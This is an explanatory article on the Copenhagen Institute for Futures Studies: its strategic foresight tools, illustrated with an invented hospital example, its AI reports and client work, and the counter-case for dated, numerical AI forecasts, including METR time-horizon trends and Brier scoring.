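# The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies: its foresight methods and their use on AI

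## The institute and how its foresight toolkit works

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies is a Danish non-profit think tank that helps companies, public bodies and civic organisations work with long-term change. It was founded in 1969 on the initiative of Thorkil Kristensen, a former Danish minister and Secretary-General of the OECD. The World Economic Forum's profile *Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies* lists it as a membership organisation. On its page *The Institute*, the institute describes itself as self-governed and independent of commercial and political interests, with all profits going to research and non-profit work.

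The institute earns money from advice, courses and memberships, and also asks for donations. Its client page, *Advisory*, cites work with more than 70 organisations and 500 talks in 2023, and shows the logos of IKEA and Novo Nordisk, among others. Individual membership starts at 700 kroner a year before tax and includes the quarterly magazine FARSIGHT and an archive of more than 75 publications, according to the page *Futures Membership*. The institute's contact list in November 2026 named about 60 people, including 15 associated partners and three fellows.

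### Basic terms

In January 2025 the institute published its *Toolkit for Applied Strategic Foresight*, a collection of 15 tools grouped into four stages. According to its introduction, people will not learn to predict the future by using the tools, and the tools cannot determine when an organisation should act or exactly what it should do.

Strategic foresight is structured work on several possible futures, meant to improve present decisions. The institute hopes it will lead to what its page *Foresight* calls "reperception", in which people see their situation differently and notice assumptions they had taken for granted. In ordinary use, a forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a date or probability, that someone can later check. The toolkit's glossary defines forecasting more narrowly, as projecting past and present data forward, and recommends it mainly for the short term.

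The glossary also distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes or can estimate them with some confidence, from uncertainty, where they can't. A hospital with ten years of maintenance records faces risk when it estimates how often a scanner will break down. It faces uncertainty about how courts in 2035 will treat a misdiagnosis by software, because it has no comparable record to draw on. Drawing the exact line between the two takes judgement, and much of the disagreement between foresight practitioners and forecasters is about how many questions belong in each category.

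A trend is an observable direction of change, and a driver is a force that causes or shapes change. The institute concedes that the two are often impossible to tell apart in practice, since a trend in one area can drive change in another. A weak signal is an early, easily missed sign of a change that may grow or fade. A scenario is a coherent story of one possible future. The institute writes several scenarios at once and does not assign them probabilities.

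### Awareness of change

Most projects begin with one of two kinds of scanning. Environmental scanning gathers data on trends that are already visible. Horizon scanning is an organised search for weak signals outside the areas the organisation already watches, often at the fringes of technology, culture or the economy. The institute warns against treating horizon scanning as an ordinary search, because people tend to find what they are looking for. It advises scanners to collect odd items at first and filter them later.

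The team records each finding in the same fixed fields so that it can compare findings later. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of a hospital planning to 2035.

| Field | What the scanner writes | Invented hospital entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A name that captures the signal | Insurer pays for AI-only X-ray reading |
| Description | What it is, where it is emerging, why it matters and to whom | A small foreign insurer covers wrist X-rays that no radiologist has seen |
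| Awareness | Whether the organisation knew of it, and whether it changes what the organisation knew | New to the hospital |
| Strength or imminence | A score, for example 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Impact | A score, for example 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Implications | Possible consequences | Radiologists spend their time on hard cases |
| Opposing | Developments that could cancel the impact | A court requires a doctor's signature on every reading |
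| Horizons | How the signal might develop in the near and far future | Near: other minor injuries. Far: most routine imaging |
| References | Publication or interview | Trade-press article |

The team draws up a list of drivers from the scan, often sorting them under the six headings of the PESTEL scheme (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal). The institute wants drivers worded neutrally, so that each can turn out in more than one way. For example, it prefers "impact of automation on jobs" to "job loss from automation". The hospital's planners settle on four drivers: AI capability, patient acceptance of AI, liability rules and the staff shortage. The neutral wording for the last would be "supply of clinical staff", but the planners keep "shortage" because they regard one as near certain.

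Megatrends supply the steadier background. A megatrend is a bundle of trends that shapes societies over a long period, at least 10 to 15 years in the institute's usage. Its report *Global megatrends*, in circulation by 2024, has 15 of them in four groups:

- World: globalisation; population growth; environmental change and sustainability.
- People and society: an ageing world; individualisation and empowerment; focus on health; urbanisation.
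- Technology and science: AI and automation; biotech revolution; greater interconnectedness; engineering advances.
- Economy: network economy; service economy; economic growth; concentration of wealth.

The institute formed its megatrends by merging more than a hundred smaller trends, discarding many groupings on the way. It admits that this is one way to group them and that the European Commission counts 14 megatrends. Local trends can run against a megatrend, as when Germany's population shrinks while the world's grows.

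The institute's list of 15 megatrends does not fully support its claim that megatrends are the only "relative certainty" available about the future. A clear trajectory was an important criterion for selection, yet in the report's summary of economic growth the institute describes future trajectories as "much less certain" than past benefits. The institute seems aware that the term is loose. On its 2026 page *Research*, it writes that the term has suffered from arbitrary use and "conceptual inflation", and announces a new megatrends publication with a tighter definition. Under that definition, a megatrend has a durable direction, is embedded in social structures, belongs to a particular historical period and withstands sudden events and short-term decisions. Some of the 15 may not meet this definition.

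This stage also includes the Delphi method. A panel of experts anonymously judges statements about the future over two or more rounds, and between rounds the experts see the group's answers and arguments.

### Dynamics of change

The impact/uncertainty matrix makes a long list of drivers useful by ranking each one on how much it could change the matter at hand and how unclear its direction is. Drivers with high impact and low uncertainty belong in every scenario and probably in current plans too. Those with high impact and high uncertainty are critical uncertainties, which are used to build the scenarios. The organisation sets low-impact drivers aside for now but continues to monitor them.

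A driver counts as uncertain if its direction is unclear, even if it is certain to matter. For each uncertain driver, the team should be able to describe two extreme but plausible outcomes, which the institute calls polarities. The institute also cautions against marking a driver as certain merely because one outcome would be unwelcome.

The hospital planners place the shortage in the high-impact, low-uncertainty corner and treat the other three as critical uncertainties. The polarities for AI capability are that by 2035 clinical software reliably handles routine cases on its own, or that it remains useful only when a clinician checks each result. For liability, either the supplier is liable for the decisions of an approved system, or a clinician is liable for every decision.

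Cross-impact analysis then examines how the drivers act on each other. The team fills in a grid, scoring the effect of each row on each column from 0 (none) through 1 (limited) and 2 (medium) to 3 (strong and direct). Adding across a row gives the active sum, a measure of how strongly one driver moves the rest. Adding down a column gives the passive sum, how strongly the rest move it. The hospital's invented scores are these:

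| Effect of row on column | AI capability | Patient acceptance | Liability rules | Staff shortage | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Patient acceptance | 0 | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Liability rules | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Staff shortage | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Passive sum | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | |

AI capability has the highest active sum, and almost none of the hospital's other drivers influence it. Patient acceptance is close to the reverse, since it mostly follows the other drivers. Liability rules both affect the other drivers and depend on them. The scores are opinions, and the grid contains only what the team thought to include. The scale also records how strong an influence is but not its direction. A 2 from capability to rules could mean that better software leads legislators to relax the law, or to tighten it out of fear.

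### Alternative futures

The institute describes two ways of building scenarios, and prefers the more laborious one, the 2 x 2 method, when a decision is at stake. The team picks two critical uncertainties, draws them as crossed axes with opposite outcomes at the ends of each, and writes a full story for each of the four quadrants. The planners choose liability rules and capability, the two drivers with the highest active sums.

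The method requires the two axes to be independent of each other, "so that they don't collapse", but the planners' own scores show that capability and rules are linked. Capability affects rules with a score of 2, and rules affect capability with a score of 1. Replacing either one with patient acceptance would not fix this, because capability affects acceptance with a score of 2, and acceptance and rules affect each other with a score of 2. The most weakly linked pair in the grid is capability and staff shortage (1 and 0), but staff shortage can't serve as an axis because it is nearly certain and so has only one plausible direction.

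If the two axes are linked, some of the four scenarios become doubtful. If capable software leads legislators to relax liability rules, strong AI under strict liability is hard to believe, and so is weak AI under relaxed liability. If it leads them to tighten the rules, the other two scenarios are hard to believe instead. The institute sets no score at which two axes stop counting as independent, so the planners have to judge. They keep all four scenarios but require each story to explain how its combination came about, and they include the staff shortage in every one.

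- "Delegated care" (strong AI, supplier liable): software deals with routine cases alone. The hospital moves its scarce staff to complicated patients, acceptance grows with the record of results, and the hospital comes to depend on two or three suppliers.
- "The signature queue" (strong AI, clinician liable): after an early scandal, parliament makes a clinician answer for every decision, and never revisits the law. The software finishes in seconds. Patients wait days, because too few people are there to sign.
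- "Licensed too early" (weak AI, supplier liable): lawmakers act on promises the software does not keep. Hospitals buy freely, the systems fail on unusual patients, staff lose hours to corrections and acceptance falls.
- "Pen and paper" (weak AI, clinician liable): AI stays with notes and rosters. The shortage bites hardest here and the hospital closes beds.

The institute says scenarios should be vivid, plausible, internally consistent, memorable and different in kind from one another, and that they should challenge received opinion and help with decisions. It also reports that executives who find a scenario too extreme often become more confident in their original view, and that they dismiss tame scenarios as pointless. This claim is based on practitioners' experience, and the toolkit cites no experiment for it.

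The quicker way to build scenarios uses four ready-made plots from the futurist Jim Dator. In continuation, business as usual persists. In decline, a crisis degrades the present system. In constraint (or discipline), society adapts to limits. In transformation, new technology or social change fundamentally changes how things work. For the hospital, continuation might mean a slowly worsening staff shortage as AI tools arrive one by one, and decline might mean a funding crisis that shuts departments. Constraint might mean openly rationing care to fit the staff available, and transformation might mean that routine diagnosis moves out of the hospital entirely. This method uses no axes, so it avoids the independence problem. However, the plots are generic, and the institute considers them less suited to a specific decision. It also advises against writing decline as a plain worst case or transformation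 as a utopia in which technology solves everything.

Three Horizons is a method for studying how one system replaces another. Horizon 1 (H1) is today's dominant system, H3 is a transformed future one, and H2 is the transition between them. All three exist at once in different proportions, since traces of H3 are already visible today. The team describes H1 first, then H3, then H2, because it needs a picture of H3 to tell which innovations in the transition prolong H1 and which lead towards H3. At the hospital, H1 is a clinician who examines, decides and signs. H3 might be routine diagnosis at home, with the hospital reserved for complex care. Software that drafts a doctor's notes makes H1 cheaper and prolongs its life, while a legal trial in which an approved system discharges low-risk patients points towards H3.

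### Strategic insights and action

Wind-tunnelling uses the scenarios to inform a decision. The team lists its strategic options and marks whether each would have a positive effect, need modification, or do harm in each scenario. One option the hospital is considering is a programme to train existing staff to check AI output. Another is a ten-year contract for autonomous diagnosis, which would let it hire fewer diagnostic staff.

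| Option | Delegated care | The signature queue | Licensed too early | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff to check AI | Needs modification | Positive | Positive | Needs modification |
| Ten-year AI contract | Positive | Needs modification | Negative | Negative |

Training is useful wherever people have to take responsibility for the software's work. In "Delegated care" the hospital would have trained more checkers than it needs, and in "Pen and paper" there is little to check. The contract is an excellent choice in "Delegated care", but in the signature queue it works only if the hospital keeps enough clinicians to sign. In the two weak-AI futures, the hospital has paid for a disappointing service and has too few people to do the work instead.

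The institute sorts options by such patterns. An option that brings benefits in all or most scenarios is robust, and the organisation should pursue it as a "no-regret" move if it has the money. If an option does well only in particular scenarios, the team can rework it or keep it as a contingency plan. A "big bet" could bring a breakthrough or a disaster, depending on which scenario occurs. The contract is a big bet. Training is not quite robust, and the planners might run it in stages so that they can stop early.

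A link between the axes changes how the options compare. If capable software leads to relaxed rules, only "Delegated care" and "Pen and paper" are credible. Training then needs modification in both, while the contract turns out very well in one and very badly in the other. If capable software instead leads to stricter rules, training does well in both remaining futures and the contract in neither. A planner who skipped the independence check would miss this. The table also doesn't show which future is more likely, because the institute doesn't assign probabilities to scenarios, a choice it defends in its work on AI.

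Backcasting, another tool of this stage, starts from a chosen future and works backwards to the events and actions that would have led there.

### Borrowed tools and the Copenhagen Frame

The institute invented little of this itself, and it credits its sources in the toolkit. Three Horizons comes from Bill Sharpe and the archetypes from Dator. The institute adapted the impact/uncertainty matrix from Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991), and its accounts of Delphi and cross-impact analysis follow T. J. Gordon's chapters in a methods handbook. Sohail Inayatullah developed two tools that the hospital did not use, the Futures Triangle and Causal Layered Analysis. The Futures Triangle sets the push of present trends against the pull of imagined futures and the weight of history. Causal Layered Analysis examines the beliefs underlying an issue, and the institute often reduces its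 four layers to three. Jerome Glenn's Futures Wheel traces the knock-on effects of a change, and Stewart Brand's Pace Layers separate fast change from slow. The institute cites the British government's *Futures Toolkit* and its own earlier handbook, *Using the Future* (2020), for wind-tunnelling. It mainly contributed the selection of tools and practical advice from its client work.

The institute's overall plan for that client work is the *Copenhagen Frame*, which has five elements and emphasises broad participation. The first, "Future Frame", sets the project's vision, organisation and desired outcomes. At the hospital, managers would use this stage to agree on the 2035 horizon and on which decision the work should inform. "Explore Change" covers research and data collection, which is where the scanning and driver work fit. "Anticipate Futures" is the scenario stage. In "Activation and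 Sensemaking", participants work out what each future would mean for them and turn that into activities and recommendations. Wind-tunnelling fits naturally at this stage.

The 2 x 2 method generally takes a series of participatory workshops. The hospital might hold one to agree on drivers, another to score the grids and choose axes, and a third to test options against the finished stories, with nurses, patients and a lawyer attending as well as managers. Every score in the example is somebody's judgement, so the result depends on who attends. The last element, "Transforming the Present", refers to the lasting change the project makes in individuals and the organisation. The institute gives no measure for it, so the hospital would have to decide what counts as success.

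## How the institute studies AI and why it declines to predict

Bugge Holm Hansen and Sofie Hvitved, the institute's heads of technology and media, lead its work on AI. *Exploring the Futures of Technology*, a report the institute published in January 2025, calls the future "inherently unpredictable". Hansen applied this to AI in *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, an interview in the institute's magazine, Farsight. Hansen said a futurist's job is to make sure that societies prepare for all the directions AI could take, not to predict its trajectory.

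### The argument against predicting

The future of AI depends partly on choices that nobody has made yet. Hansen argues that technology develops within politics and culture, and that alternative futures for technology are "alternative power structures", because somebody decides what to build, for whom and for what purpose. A handful of private companies make many of those decisions today. On this view, a forecast can help bring about the future it describes, because people who accept that future as inevitable are less likely to contest the decisions that lead to it.

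AI also acts through other systems, which respond to it. Hansen (2026) expects AI to become "ambient infrastructure", with organisations treating its outputs as reliable because they are fast, cheap and scalable. That changes what people believe and how institutions allocate resources, and these changes feed back on each other. Planners therefore need to know more than what the technology will be able to do. If the invented hospital's managers knew for certain that software would handle routine cases reliably by 2035, they still wouldn't know whether to sign the ten-year AI contract. It works well if parliament makes the supplier liable, but needs modification if parliament requires a clinician to answer for every decision.

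A single expected future can also make planners too confident. If a forecaster gives capable software a 60% chance, a busy board might treat it as certain. If the hospital then signs the contract and hires fewer diagnostic staff, it has a 40% chance of ending up with poor software and too few people. Antonia Kerle, Chief Technical Advisor in the BBC's research and development department, who has a background in economic forecasting, says in Farsight's *How the BBC Uses Foresight to Prepare for an AI-mediated Future* that forecasting ties the analyst to particular data sets, proxies and model assumptions. In the BBC's scenario work, small changes in policy, AI capability or industry dynamics led to very different outcomes. If nobody can foresee such changes, an organisation may gain more from options that work in several futures than from a better estimate of one.

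This is a good argument against relying on a forecast of the technology alone, but a weaker one against using probabilities. Knowing that the software will work would rule out the two futures in which the hospital's contract does harm, which is useful even while the law is unsettled. The board that took "60%" to mean "coming" misread the forecast, and could learn to read it better. No organisation can prepare for everything, and planners who leave out a fifth scenario because it seems far-fetched have made a rough judgement of probability without writing it down.

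The institute's futurists also predict more than their stated position suggests. Hansen writes that AI will "almost certainly" play a far more significant role in decisions, work and daily life, and names gradual overreliance as the most likely risk. In the magazine interview, Hvitved rules out one possible future by calling it a "false belief" that heavy regulation can stop AI development. In practice, the institute declines to give dates or numbers or to rank scenarios, but it does predict the direction of change.

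### The AI-mediated framework

The institute's main model of AI comes from the 2025 report. A process, interaction or decision is AI-mediated when AI acts as the intermediary by analysing data, automating tasks or making recommendations. The model places the human at the centre, surrounded by four layers. The right-hand column applies the model to the hospital.

| Part of the framework | What the institute puts in it | At the hospital |
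|---|---|---|
| The augmented human | A participant with a "liquid identity" and several digital representations | A patient who uses a personal AI assistant to report symptoms |
| AI-mediated intelligence | Systems that personalise and adapt interactions, using contextual data and AI agents | Software that sorts patients by urgency and suggests a diagnosis |
| Experience-enabling technologies | Tools that bridge the digital and physical worlds, such as immersive interfaces and AI in physical devices | Sensors that monitor patients at home |
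| Foundational infrastructure | Scalable systems that support the inner layers, such as interoperable platforms and quantum computing | Shared patient records and the computers that run them |
| Worldview | Narratives, cultural norms and values, ethics and governance | Liability law and patients' trust in AI |

The outermost layer is the most useful part, because a hospital that began with a supplier's product list could easily overlook liability and trust, which determine whether the product is useful. Unlike a cross-impact grid, though, the framework doesn't show which layers affect which others, or how strongly. It works as a checklist, and no event could show it to be wrong. Placing the human at the centre is partly a statement of values. A diagram of who currently holds power over AI might instead place the handful of companies Hansen mentions there.

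The institute expects interaction without AI mediation to become rarer. It notes that some people will opt out because they worry about privacy or "mental obesity", a loss of the ability to think deeply or independently, but it thinks most people are likely to prefer convenience.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The 2025 report covers ten trends and issues:

- big and small data
- AI that understands context
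- AI agents
- AI clones of individual people
- AI in physical devices
- humanoid robots
- technology with both civilian and military uses
- the uncertainty of scaling
- AI's environmental effects
- quantum computing

Each chapter ends with five questions for companies, and the report ends with ten broader ones. On agents, for example, the institute asks which safeguards would keep autonomous systems accountable and safe when the stakes are high, and how companies should prepare for new liability rules. The institute assigns no probabilities to outcomes. The questions could start a useful discussion in a company that has not thought about agents, but they would be less useful to one already choosing between two suppliers.

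Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The institute gives it one sentence, calling the debate over whether current developments will lead to AGI or superintelligence a "contentious topic". It also says that exploring scenarios in more depth is outside the report's scope. The report therefore covers only the early stages of the institute's toolkit and does not reach wind-tunnelling. The brief treatment of AGI is hard to reconcile with that toolkit, because AGI looks like a clear case of a critical uncertainty, and experts' disagreement about it is a reason to build scenarios around it.

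The 2026 edition, *Exploring the Futures of Technology 2.0*, presents ten signals to follow as indicators of wider shifts. It adds three horizons of AI-mediated transformation and includes an "agentic loop" in the framework. The term commonly means a cycle in which an AI system acts, observes the result and chooses its next action. Software without such a loop might suggest a scan and wait for a doctor to decide, while an agent could order the scan, read it and book the follow-up appointment. The edition also widens the focus from the individual to workflows, whole organisations and the markets they compete in.

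### Checking the 2025 report against events

The institute's 2025 report covers a particular year, so a reader can look back at it in December 2026. However, the reader could clearly judge only a few of its statements right or wrong.

| Statement in the 2025 report | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People created an estimated 90% of the world's data in the past two years | Checkable in principle, but the institute names no source |
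| The AlphaFold protein database won the Nobel Prize in 2024 | Wrong: Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the chemistry prize, for predicting protein structures |
| 6G infrastructure is critical for real-time AI applications | Wrong if taken literally, since people hold live conversations with AI assistants over existing networks |
| AI clones "may begin" to have practical uses in isolated cases by 2025 | One example would confirm it, and nothing could refute it |
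| Agentic AI is one of 2025's most transformative advances | Right in direction, since agents spread, but "transformative" has no measure |
| Interaction without AI mediation will become increasingly rare | Checkable in part, but without a date or threshold |
| Quantum computing is moving closer to practical use | Not checkable without a milestone |

The factual claims are the easiest to check, and two of them are wrong. Most of the statements about the future lack a date, a threshold or both. Although the institute can fairly say it was not trying to forecast, it did say which direction things would move, and without thresholds neither the institute nor its readers can tell how accurate those statements are.

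### The 99% claim

One of the institute's futurists, Timothy Shoup, did once make a bet about AI with a number and a date. Shoup's colleague Hvitved (2022) reported it in *What if 99% of the metaverse is made by AI?*, published in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shoup would bet on AI generating 99% to 99.9% of the internet's content by 2025 to 2030, but only "in the scenario where GPT-3 'gets loose'". GPT-3 was OpenAI's language model at the time. Hvitved introduced the bet by calling any attempt to forecast a particular percentage futile.

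Later accounts gave the condition less weight. Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023) opens with a prediction by experts at the institute that AI could generate 99.9% of all internet content by 2030. Shoup's condition appears only in the second paragraph.

Recent measurements are far lower. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used two AI detectors and corrected for the pages each one missed or wrongly flagged. About 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that pace, it would reach just under 60% at the end of 2030.

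Other studies count different things and arrive at different figures. In *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), the Pew Research Center used one detector on English-language pages and found signs of AI authorship in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. Among pages of all ages, the share was roughly 10%, The Next Web (2026) reported. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that about 9% of new US newspaper articles in summer 2025 were partly or fully AI-generated.

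If ChatGPT's release counts as GPT-3 getting loose, the bet failed at the 2025 end of its range and looks very unlikely to succeed by 2030. But Hvitved's article doesn't define "gets loose", and the studies measure only text on webpages, not images, videos or posts inside apps. Nobody can settle the bet cleanly, because Shoup stated it as precisely as a forecast but didn't define the terms needed to score it.

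### AI as a foresight tool

The institute also wants to use AI in its own foresight work. It runs the H3 AI Lab, named after the transformed future system in the Three Horizons framework. The institute's earlier page *AI Lab* lists Hansen, Hvitved and the chief executive, Daria Krivonos, as the lab's leaders.

The lab is developing "liquid foresight", which the institute describes as modular, AI-driven and built on curiosity, co-creation and strategic relevance. The planned projects are "agentic dashboards", simulations, "future swarm tools" and scenario cycles in which AI takes part. At the hospital, agents might read court rulings and trade journals every night and add new entries to the table of signals. The planners could then repeat their wind-tunnelling whenever an important driver changed, instead of waiting for the next round of workshops.

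The institute writes on the earlier page that the lab is about rethinking foresight's relevance in a future where decision-making may be very different, rather than making foresight more efficient. In the Farsight interview, Hansen contrasts traditional slow foresight with fast foresight, where AI helps find patterns and summarise large amounts of data. Hansen worries that a system trained on what people already know may reinforce existing narratives instead of helping anyone imagine new futures.

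Practitioners most often value AI for its efficiency, which the lab plays down. For *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of these, 69% used it for trend analysis, 63% for scenario development and 60% for horizon scanning. The benefit they named most often was saving time (39%), compared with 12% for generating ideas.

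The survey report distinguishes three levels of AI use. Most commonly, practitioners use AI to gather and summarise research, which speeds up the work by about 10 to 15%. Some also use it to suggest scenarios and test ideas. A very small group builds custom tools and agents into the whole process, which is the level closest to liquid foresight.

Many respondents shared Hansen's worry. Their most common concern was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output (30%). Experts also reported that AI has difficulty identifying unknown or improbable signals, because it draws on existing knowledge. Horizon scanning is meant to find such signals, so the 60% who use AI for it may be relying on AI where it is weakest. Only 27% of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work.

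These figures may not represent the whole profession, because the respondents came from networks run by the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation. They may also be out of date, since AI models have improved considerably since mid-2025. A survey of opinions also can't show whether AI produces better scenarios. Of the respondents who had used AI, 43% called it essential or highly useful, against 16% of those who hadn't. Using AI may have persuaded people of its value, or people who already liked it may have been quicker to try it.

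### Work for clients

The institute has published accounts of AI projects with the BBC, Danish libraries and Danish media companies. All the accounts come from the institute or its clients, and none includes an outside evaluation.

The institute worked with the BBC's research and development department and its generative AI programme, according to the institute's case page. They used workshops and scenarios built on critical uncertainties to study how generative AI might affect the media industry and public service media. Kerle found that this approach helped colleagues who tended to see a technology as either irrelevant or the biggest disruptor ever. It let them agree that a technology might matter before they knew how much.

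Kerle says that the results shaped the department's strategy and guided the generative AI programme's work plan. The project is internal, and Kerle doesn't name a BBC decision that it changed. Several colleagues told Kerle that the workshop was one of the best sessions they had attended. That is decent evidence that the process won support, which matters in a large organisation, but it doesn't show that the strategy improved.

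For the Danish libraries, the institute interviewed people across the sector, wrote a "Future Brief" on trends and uncertainties, and held scenario workshops with library leaders and policymakers. This work produced *A Shared AI Vision for the Collective Library Sector*, which sets out four ambitions: citizens' digital literacy, libraries' own understanding of technology, a sound digital infrastructure and a national conversation about AI. The institute presents them as benchmarks for discussion that do not bind individual libraries. It reports no resulting change in budgets, services or training. The ambitions would make sense in almost any future, so they are robust in the toolkit's terms, but the sector might well have chosen the same four without scenarios.

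The institute and the Center for AI at the Danish School of Media and Journalism run AI MediaLab Denmark, a two-year programme. The school leads experiments and prototype development with journalists and news organisations. The institute is developing the Futures Friction Kit with selected media organisations, to help them check whether their strategies and investments fit plausible future developments. The kit will be free, and teams can use its methods with or without AI. The institute plans to launch it in December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effects.

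The Google News Initiative funds the programme with an unrestricted grant, and the institute says that all partners keep full editorial and professional independence. Hansen has warned that technology platforms will take over the media industry's market if the industry does not take control of the shift to AI. How directly the kit addresses newsrooms' dependence on companies such as Google will be one test of the partners' independence.

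## The case for dated and numerical AI forecasts

Forecasters reply to the institute that a decision depends on a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose the invented hospital's ten-year AI contract would save 30 million kroner in the "Delegated care" future, where the software works and the supplier is liable, and lose 20 million in any other. If p is the probability of "Delegated care", the expected gain in millions is 30p − 20(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 40%. A board that signs is therefore acting as if p were above 40%. A cautious board may want a wider margin, which raises the threshold.

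Stating a forecast's probability as a number lets colleagues find out that they disagree. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Their answers ran from about 20% to 80%. A number with a date also lets people check the forecast later and correct it.

Probabilities can also account for linked axes, which are a problem for the 2 x 2 method. Suppose the hospital's advisers estimate a 60% chance that the software will be capable. They put the chance of supplier liability at 70% if it is and 30% if it isn't. Multiplying gives 42% for "Delegated care", 18% for "The signature queue", 12% for "Licensed too early" and 28% for "Pen and paper". The 42% is only two points above the contract's 40% threshold, so a small change in the estimates could reverse the decision. The board might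 well then prefer an option that works in several futures, as the institute recommends.

### Extrapolating a trend

One source of such numbers is a past trend. The most widely used trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which explains its method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

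P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

where T is the time a person needs, P is the model's chance of success and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At T = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

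h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

where h0 is the horizon today. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest update on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record, which starts in 2019, and 130.8 days for models since 2023. The table starts from 40 hours and applies each rate.

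| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest figure) | 403 hours, or 10 working weeks | 4,060 hours, or about two working years |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 277 hours, or 7 weeks | 1,920 hours, or nearly a year |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 145 hours, or under 4 weeks | 525 hours, or 13 weeks |

After two years, the fastest rate gives nearly eight times the result of the slowest, so the choice of period matters a great deal. An error in the starting point matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate, that would move every date in the forecast about four months earlier or later. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in the same reanalysis.

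METR assumes steady doubling because, for models up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway, so the data so far could not show where the curve would level off. That supports extrapolating for a year or two, but it isn't evidence that the trend will last.

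Doublings of task length may not all be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time that includes the easy stretch could overstate the pace of progress on longer tasks.

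The long tasks are also the hardest to measure. On its page, last updated before the November task suite, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates.

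A planner also has to work out what the horizon means for ordinary work. A 50% success rate is poor for a hospital, and requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon sharply. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), another LessWrong thread. METR compares models with a new hire or freelancer who lacks background knowledge of the project, and most of its tasks have answers that software can check. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the horizon for real work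 inside those companies is far shorter.

Dated, numerical forecasts make mistakes easy to find. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours, and two doublings would give 20. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, more than double the old record. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative, but noted that the new estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Readers could see that the assumed doubling time had failed and revise their own plans.

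### Asking forecasters

Many questions about AI, such as how a parliament will rule on medical liability, lack the long series of measurements that extrapolation needs. For these questions, researchers ask people for probabilities and later score them against what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers two questions for the hospital:

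| Question | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator approve AI-only X-ray reading by June? | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will parliament change the liability law by June? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The mean is 0.065, which is better than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to every question. But two questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck, and a fair comparison between forecasters needs many questions that all of them have answered.

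Squaring the errors penalizes exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. Reporting any probability other than the one you believe worsens the expected score, so the best strategy is always to report what you believe. Pundits often have an incentive to exaggerate, because an audience may remember one bold success and forget several failures.

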